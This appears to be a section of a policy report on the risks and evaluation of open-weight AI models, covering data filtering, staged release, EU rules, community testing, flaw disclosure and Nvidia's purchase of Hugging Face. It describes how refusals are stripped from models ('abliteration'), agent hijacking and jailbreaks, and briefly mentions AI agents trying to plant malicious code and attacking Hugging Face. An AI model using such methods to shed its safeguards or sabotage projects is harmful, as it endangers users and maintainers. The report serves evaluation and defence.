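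Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. *Circuit breaking*, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. But experts are better than novices at finding and interpreting such material, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks background knowledge is worse at searching for what it needs.

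Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. It doesn't reliably prevent toxic language, which requires no special knowledge, and it may be a poor fit for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. The results may differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* because of the strictness of the filter or the size of the model. Casper and colleagues complain that developers seldom report how much data they removed, which makes such comparisons difficult.

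A developer that filters its training data should still do worst-case fine-tuning, and should give the fine-tuned model search tools and relevant documents. Otherwise the test will cover only the attacks that filtering handles best.

### Marginal risk and the lag behind closed models

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. OpenAI gave it more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because it could do little after publishing the weights. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss and performed about as well on biology tests, which lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

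This is also the main problem with relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose ten developers in turn publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the best existing one on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the best model available to everyone now scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer could do this by setting a level of ability above which it won't publish weights, whatever its competitors have done.

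UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

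When open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months, each new open-weight model adds less to what a determined attacker could already do, because the attacker could have tried to get similar help from a closed model earlier. But the closed model's developer could have noticed the attempt and banned the account. The marginal risk of publishing a model like GLM-5.2 therefore comes less from new abilities than from making existing abilities available without monitoring.

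The lag is also roughly the time defenders have to fix their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models, appeared in April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. UK AISI warns, however, that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match that jump.

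Price affects marginal risk too. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although each attempt would usually get less far.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tailor its set-up to them. The estimate also doesn't measure what an adversary could achieve through worst-case fine-tuning, so the real lag could be shorter. It covers only hacking, so a developer can't use it to argue that a model adds little risk in biology.

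The decision should also take into account the benefits of publishing. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer or worrying that the developer will change or withdraw the model. Safety researchers can also study the model's internals without asking permission.

### Testing before, during and after release

| | Testing before release | Staged release | Testing after release |
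|---|---|---|---|
| Example | gpt-oss | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
| What outsiders can examine | Whatever the developer shows them | Usually the model on the developer's servers | The weights, including modified versions |
| What a bad result can change | Whether the developer releases the model at all | Whether it publishes the weights | How defenders prepare, and perhaps the next model |
| Main weakness | The developer controls access | The period before publication may be short | Nobody can recall the copies |

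In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. In the meantime, it can watch how people use the model, stop misuse and change its plans. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of the model's hacking skills.

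Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models on offensive hacking tasks but better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Such a finding could justify delaying the weights, but Moonshot's schedule left only about seven weekdays for outsiders to test the model and for the company to respond. A developer that wants to use the first stage for testing, and not only for marketing, should allow at least the 20 business days that AEF-1 recommends for an evaluation, and announce beforehand which results would delay the weights. It could also let outsiders fine-tune the model on its servers during that time, since anyone will be able to fine-tune it once the weights are published.

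Researchers have proposed other intermediate stages. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with its help. Casper and colleagues say that current such methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

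Once the weights are published, testers don't need the developer's permission. They can fine-tune the model, inspect its internals and take as long as they like, and the developer can't redact their report. Government testers can therefore examine models from Chinese companies that might never invite them. CAISI has assessed several, including DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking after its release that November. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

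CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* came out on July 8, 2026, 22 days after the model. It found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and UK AISI found the same, which makes both results more credible. Overall, CAISI found the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The size of the lag depends on what testers measure. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier in overall abilities (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*), while UK AISI found it only five months behind on short hacking tasks.

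Testers who don't depend on the developer can still have their own interests. NIST quoted the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in its announcement of CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's measurements may be sound, but a government that wants its own country's companies to win has a reason to emphasise some results over others. Other testers can check CAISI's results because DeepSeek's weights are public.

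### The EU's open-source exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source developers from part of its rules on general-purpose models. To qualify, a developer must release its model under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it freely, and publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. An exempt developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A developer based outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

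These exemptions don't apply to models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, the Code's rules on outside evaluators also apply.

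Publishing the weights isn't always enough to qualify for the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer loses the exemptions if it charges for access to the model, or if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. The Act has another exemption for open-source AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them, but it doesn't cover high-risk uses, banned practices or the Act's transparency duties.

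People who modify a published model usually take on few of these duties. According to the guidelines, someone generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer is still responsible for testing for this kind of tampering before publishing the weights.

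## Open-source communities as evaluators and threat modellers

Many people who test open-weight models share their code and results for anyone to use. Some belong to research collectives such as EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and later became a non-profit. Others maintain evaluation software or run *model hubs* such as Hugging Face. Independent researchers also take part, as do volunteers who modify published models and redistribute the modified versions, such as ones compressed to run on a home computer.

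"Open source" describes work that is shared openly, whoever pays for it. For example, UK AISI, a government institute, built the evaluation software Inspect with Meridian Labs and helped create Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that anyone can contribute to.

### Shared software and corrected scores

Testing a language model usually means loading questions, putting them to the model and marking its answers. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness provides common code for these steps. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) draws on its developers' three years of experience. It describes models that are sensitive to the details of a test's set-up, and a field in which much of the knowledge about running tests was folklore.

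In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Engineers at Hugging Face compared three programs that ran the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU. The largest LLaMA model scored about 64 percent with two of them and about 49 percent with the third, the Harness's version at the time. With that version it also scored lower than Falcon, a rival model that it beat with the other two.

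The programs differed in how they decided which answer the model had chosen. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives the word "The" a 40 percent chance of coming next, "B" 25 percent, and the letters A, C and D less. A program that compares only the four letters marks the answer right, but one that requires the most likely token to be the correct letter marks it wrong. The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their wording, which gave different results again. All three methods are defensible, but their scores can't be fairly compared with each other. EleutherAI's maintainers later revised their version.

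This problem came to light only after public complaints. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a community store of test results that would make such conflicts easier to spot. It keeps conflicting LLaMA scores as separate valid records, and the accompanying information shows the discrepancy. Anyone can contribute results or write a program that converts them to the common format, and a small group of core maintainers has the final say in disputes.

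Inspect divides a test into a task (the questions), a solver (the system that answers them) and a scorer (which marks the answers). Testers can replace one part and keep the others, for instance to see whether a model does better with web search. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses this structure to check multiple-choice tests for questions that models may have seen before, questions they can answer by a shortcut, and questions that are badly written.

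Two people can run the same code and reach different conclusions. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) audits 124 tests from Inspect Evals and distinguishes running a test from reproducing a claim based on it. The claim may depend on unwritten rules as well as the code, such as how to count missing answers. If a model crashes on 10 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the others right, its score is 60 percent if the crashes count as failures and 67 percent if they are excluded.

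Developers could help by publishing exactly how they ran their own tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. Only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability tests, and only IBM had done so for a risk test. Outsiders can rerun the other companies' tests with their own prompts, but if the scores differ, they may not be able to tell whose set-up caused the difference.

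### Model internals and neglected languages

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied how 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, refuse requests. They recorded each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and calculated the average difference. This gave a single direction in the activations that was strongly linked to refusing. When they removed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but kept most of their other abilities. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too.

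This finding helped both attackers and defenders. Volunteers adopted the method, which they call "abliteration", to publish versions of popular models that rarely refuse. Developers learned that someone could remove refusals without training the model on harmful answers. EleutherAI has also worked on defences, most notably in *Deep Ignorance*, a study with UK AISI on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data.

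Communities can also test languages and uses that a developer neglects. *Global MMLU*, a 2024 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that about 28 percent of the questions it examined from the MMLU exam required culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that required knowledge of geography, about 85 percent concerned North America or Europe. Even a good translation of the exam can therefore measure what a model knows about the West. Paid and volunteer annotators helped check the paper's translations, and the team released the exam in 42 languages with the culturally specific questions labelled.

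This work measured knowledge, so it doesn't show whether a model refuses dangerous requests in all of those languages. To test that, testers would need native speakers to help write the requests and judge the answers. Similarly, a developer that tests only the original model can't be sure that a compressed version on a volunteer's laptop refuses the same requests.

### Reporting a flaw

Someone who finds a serious flaw needs to know what to report, whom to tell and whether the company might sue. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard report form, a system for passing reports to every affected company, and legal protection for people who test in good faith.

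Forms for reporting ordinary software flaws are a good starting point. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks for the type and severity of the flaw, its location, a summary, technical details, the steps to reproduce it, proof that it works, its possible effects and any suggested fix. A report on a model's behaviour also needs further details.

- Version: the exact model, and whether the reporter used the developer's own product, another company's product or a downloaded copy.
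- Conditions: the full prompts, settings and tools.
- Frequency: how many times the reporter tried, and how often the flaw appeared.
- Spread: other models or products on which the same method works.
- Disclosure: who else knows, and when the reporter hopes to publish.

How often an attack works matters because a model can respond differently each time. OpenAI's public safety bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, accepts reports of hidden text hijacking a user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This rule makes reports easy to check but excludes some serious flaws. If 10,000 agents read a malicious web page, an attack that works 5 percent of the time would hijack about 500 of them.

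At a 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind explained that a flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on it, and that it isn't clear which of them a researcher should tell. At the same event, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented *coordinated flaw disclosure*, which adapts for AI the process by which researchers and software companies agree on when to publish a vulnerability. It adds a way to settle disputes about whether something is a flaw, which people argue about more with AI than with ordinary software.

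Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately, so a flaw affecting six companies could mean six forms and six sets of rules. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules partly address this by letting it share a report with third parties that need to fix the problem. For ordinary software, researchers can also go to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps pass a report to many suppliers. AI needs a similar body, and it should include the makers of open-weight models, because their models may have the same flaw.

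### Legal protection and who offers it

Researchers who test a company's product may break its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. A few months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a safe harbour.

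The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not use the main federal hacking law to prosecute good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, said this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, someone who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to women may not have found a security flaw.

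In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, makes limited exceptions to its terms of use, and supports researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a bank that builds a chatbot on the company's model could still object to a researcher testing the chatbot.

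OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers hijacked agents and other agent misbehaviour. It excludes *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, but OpenAI runs private programmes for some of them. Anthropic's main bounty covers its software but not its models' outputs. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request.

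Anthropic also promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on security vulnerabilities, but it alone decides who acted in good faith. In its HackerOne record from May 2026, the field for the new AI safe harbour was blank. Researchers therefore couldn't rely on that safe harbour, though the blank field doesn't prove Anthropic had rejected it.

Wan and colleagues included seven questions on what companies disclose about monitoring their models after release. Three covered bounties, a process for reporting flaws, and the company's policy on legal action against researchers, and the other four covered security incidents, misuse, work with governments, and user feedback. The table shows how many of the seven each company satisfied in 2025.

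| Disclosures out of seven | Companies with an open-weight flagship model | Companies with a closed flagship model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | IBM (7), AI21 Labs (5) | Writer (6), OpenAI (5) |
| 2 to 4 | Meta (2) | Amazon (4), Anthropic (4), Google (3), Mistral (3) |
| 0 | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Midjourney, xAI |

These scores measure disclosure, not how well a company treats researchers. Anthropic got no credit for its bounty because it hadn't published key terms. IBM got a full score for stating a policy on legal action, whether or not the policy was generous. But the zeros for Alibaba and DeepSeek are worrying, because people all over the world run and modify their models, and someone who found a flaw had no published process for reporting it.

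### A threat model for a modified open-weight model

The extortion gang from the start of this report could use an open-weight model to attack a hospital. The table gives a short threat model for such an attack. The right-hand columns show what open-source communities could add to it and what they would probably not know.

| Part of the threat model | The hospital case | What communities can add | What they may lack |
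|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A small gang with little technical skill | How much skill it takes to run such a model | Police and intelligence files on real gangs |
| Resources | A few thousand dollars, rented computers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse | Which modified versions exist, and which still work well | Stolen passwords and private tools the gang can buy |
| Path to harm | Connect the model to agent software, enter with a stolen password, spread through the network and lock the files | Which agent software people use, and where it fails | Classified methods of attack |
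| Barriers | Getting in, avoiding the hospital's security staff, and the model's mistakes | Weaknesses in open-source software the hospital uses | Flaws that governments or criminals keep secret |
| Who would notice | The hospital, and perhaps the company renting out the computers | Warnings from users who see the same tools in an attack | Investigations that are still confidential |

Knowledge of *derivatives*, modified versions of a published model, could change OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss a lot. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to find its worst-case risks, it assumed a skilled group with a large computing budget. That is sensible for an adversary trying to add new abilities, but a gang that only wants a model without refusals may need no fine-tuning skill, because it can download a version that a volunteer has already made.

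The cost of computing may not stop the gang either. At the advertised prices in UK AISI's July 2026 comparison, $1,000 would buy about 840 full-length attempts at the institute's simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or about 21 with GLM-5.2. A gang running its own modified copy would have different costs because it would pay for computers instead. The simulated network was also undefended.

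Community testers could check the important assumption that a model keeps its hacking ability when its refusals are removed. They could do this by giving the original model and a popular derivative the same hacking exercises. If the derivative does much worse, removing its refusals may have damaged the model, and the threat is smaller than the download figures suggest. If it does equally well, a criminal gang could use it without losing any hacking ability.

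Open-source maintainers also know about supply-chain attacks, which can come through model files. Pickle, an older format for storing weights, can run hidden code when someone opens the file, so a person could infect a computer just by loading a model. A threat model that covers only the model's answers would miss this kind of attack. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, and joined EleutherAI and Stability AI in paying for an outside security review of it in 2023. Maintainers also face pressure from AI agents, such as one in a UK AISI test that tried to get malicious code into a maintainer's project.

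Open-source communities are least equipped to judge biological threats. A volunteer can see that a model answers a question about a pathogen but usually can't tell whether the answer would work in a laboratory. Publishing the question and answer so that others can check them might also help someone cause harm. Government institutes and specialist groups such as SecureBio should do the detailed testing, and communities can tell them which modified versions of a model people use.

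### Obstacles and ways around them

Volunteers seldom get access to a model before its release. A developer that releases a model in stages could reserve some accounts for maintainers of public tests before it publishes the weights. Communities could also send their tests to an outside evaluator to run.

Early access usually comes with confidentiality terms that conflict with open work. OpenAI requires people it accepts into its biology bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement protects dangerous details, but a broad one could also stop a researcher from warning others that a whole class of safeguards is weak. A narrower agreement could keep only the working method secret and let the researcher publish the type of flaw, the model version and whether the company had fixed it. Researchers who can't accept confidentiality terms can study models with published weights.

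The computing needed to remove refusals from a small model is cheap, but long tests with agents are not. At UK AISI's prices, 42 full-length runs of its simulated network attack would cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $3,570 with Claude Opus. Five of the companies that Wan and colleagues studied said they gave outside researchers free credits, which helps as long as the company can't withdraw them after a bad result. Shared stores of results, such as *Every Eval Ever*, can also save people from paying to repeat a run.

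Hazardous findings are harder to handle when the weights are public. A volunteer who finds that a model gives real help with a weapon should tell the developer and a government institute privately, and publish only a general warning. Hubs can remove the model's files, which makes them harder to find, but no one knows how to recall the copies people already have.

Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid most of the legal problems of testing a company's service. They may still break the model's licence or laws on dangerous material, and a developer's safe harbour can't exempt them from criminal law. University researchers can ask their institution's lawyers, but many volunteers have nobody to ask. A legal advice fund for independent testers would help them.

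Open-source projects also suffer when volunteers leave. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), by the maintainers of Inspect Evals, describes how much work it takes to judge the quality of a new test and to reproduce results when the documentation is poor. If the one person who understands a test leaves, others may keep using it without noticing that it no longer works properly. Since May 8, 2026, contributors have hosted new tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a register. This spreads the work, but a test could change or disappear when its author loses interest. Paying two maintainers for each important test would help. Testers should also name the exact version of the code they used and keep a copy.

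### Finding and reporting incidents

A company that runs its own model can search its logs for misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs of private use. A model-hosting site can count downloads, but one download might sit unused on a laptop while another serves a million people. Nobody has a complete record of how people use open-weight models, and no known method would produce one without intrusive monitoring.

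Public incident databases fill only a little of this gap, because they depend on someone noticing the harm and identifying the model. A scam victim may know that a message was false but not that a model wrote it. An investigator who identifies the model may still not know which derivative was used. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Comparing its incident count with a closed model's would also be misleading, because the closed model's developer can find unreported cases in its logs.

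Better reports would still make it possible to spot patterns. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm from AI after release, like those for reporting the side effects of medicines. For an open-weight model, the form should include the names of the original model and the derivative, where the derivative came from, the software around it and, if possible, a *hash* of the file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly the same version. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so a different hash doesn't rule out a closely related model.

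It is often unclear who should receive such a report, because an incident might involve a Chinese developer, a volunteer who modified the model, an American model hub, a cloud company and an app maker. The best rule is to start with whoever can still stop the harm.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|
| Company running the model | Stop it and preserve the logs |
| Maker of the app or agent | Fix the product and warn its users |
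| Person who modified the model | Correct or withdraw that version |
| Model hub | Remove the file or put a warning on its page |
| Original developer | Check whether the original has the same flaw, and change the next model |
| Regulator | Warn other possible victims and look for similar cases |

A reporter may not be able to find half of these people. If the model came from a hub, the hub is a practical default recipient for the report, because its page for a derivative often lists both the uploader and the original model. The hub could forward the report to the uploader and the original model's developer, and publish how many reports it receives. That would give hubs a lot of responsibility, including for handling complaints about models that their owners or their owners' competitors made.

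### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and over three million models. Nvidia promises that the hub will remain open to every model builder and that developers won't have to use Nvidia's chips. The chipmaker expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

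In late 2025, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it feared that such a powerful investor could affect its decisions, according to Alliancy's *L’open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?*. Buying Hugging Face outright gives Nvidia much more influence than that investment would have.

Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* summarises an argument by Tobias Mann, a columnist at The Register, that Nvidia could keep all its promises and still favour its own products through better documentation, earlier compatibility, greater visibility or subsidised computing. Hugging Face's reach extends beyond its website, because the team behind llama.cpp, popular software for running models on ordinary computers, joined it in February 2026. Rival chipmakers also use the hub to test and improve their products, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy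 Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggests they may be less willing to rely on it now.

Evaluators have their own reasons to be concerned about Nvidia owning Hugging Face. Nvidia says it contributes more open models and data to the site than anyone else, and it will own the place where people find, compare and complain about its models. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents before it knew who was responsible. Under Nvidia, Hugging Face's staff might have to decide how much to publish about an attack by a company in which their owner has invested.

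Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the deal with Nvidia will spread power more widely. In Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, he says that companies selling access to closed models now have much of the control, and that Nvidia's support will help open models compete with them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support open models. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) expects that cheaper models and cloud services would leave more of the profit for chipmakers, especially Nvidia. Nvidia's money could also pay for better security and more model testing on the hub.

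Nvidia's interest in open models is a reason for caution about how Hugging Face handles evidence of those models' risks. In July, both companies signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. The signatories acknowledged that developers have less control once they release the weights, and called for targeted safeguards. Their position is reasonable, but Nvidia sells the chips these models run on and could lose money if incident reports led governments to restrict them.

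Cherney, Dastin and Godoy report in *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidias purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* that the US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department's questions are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. Because they concern competition, even a careful review might not protect evaluators.

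Nvidia's promises cover the choice of models, clouds and chips. It could also publish rules for ranking and removing models, and let an outside panel hear appeals, including those from people who report flaws in Nvidia's own models. It could give researchers the same download data that its staff can see. Evaluators shouldn't depend entirely on such promises. Universities and public archives could keep copies of important tests, results and safe models, so that researchers could keep working if the hub changed its rules.
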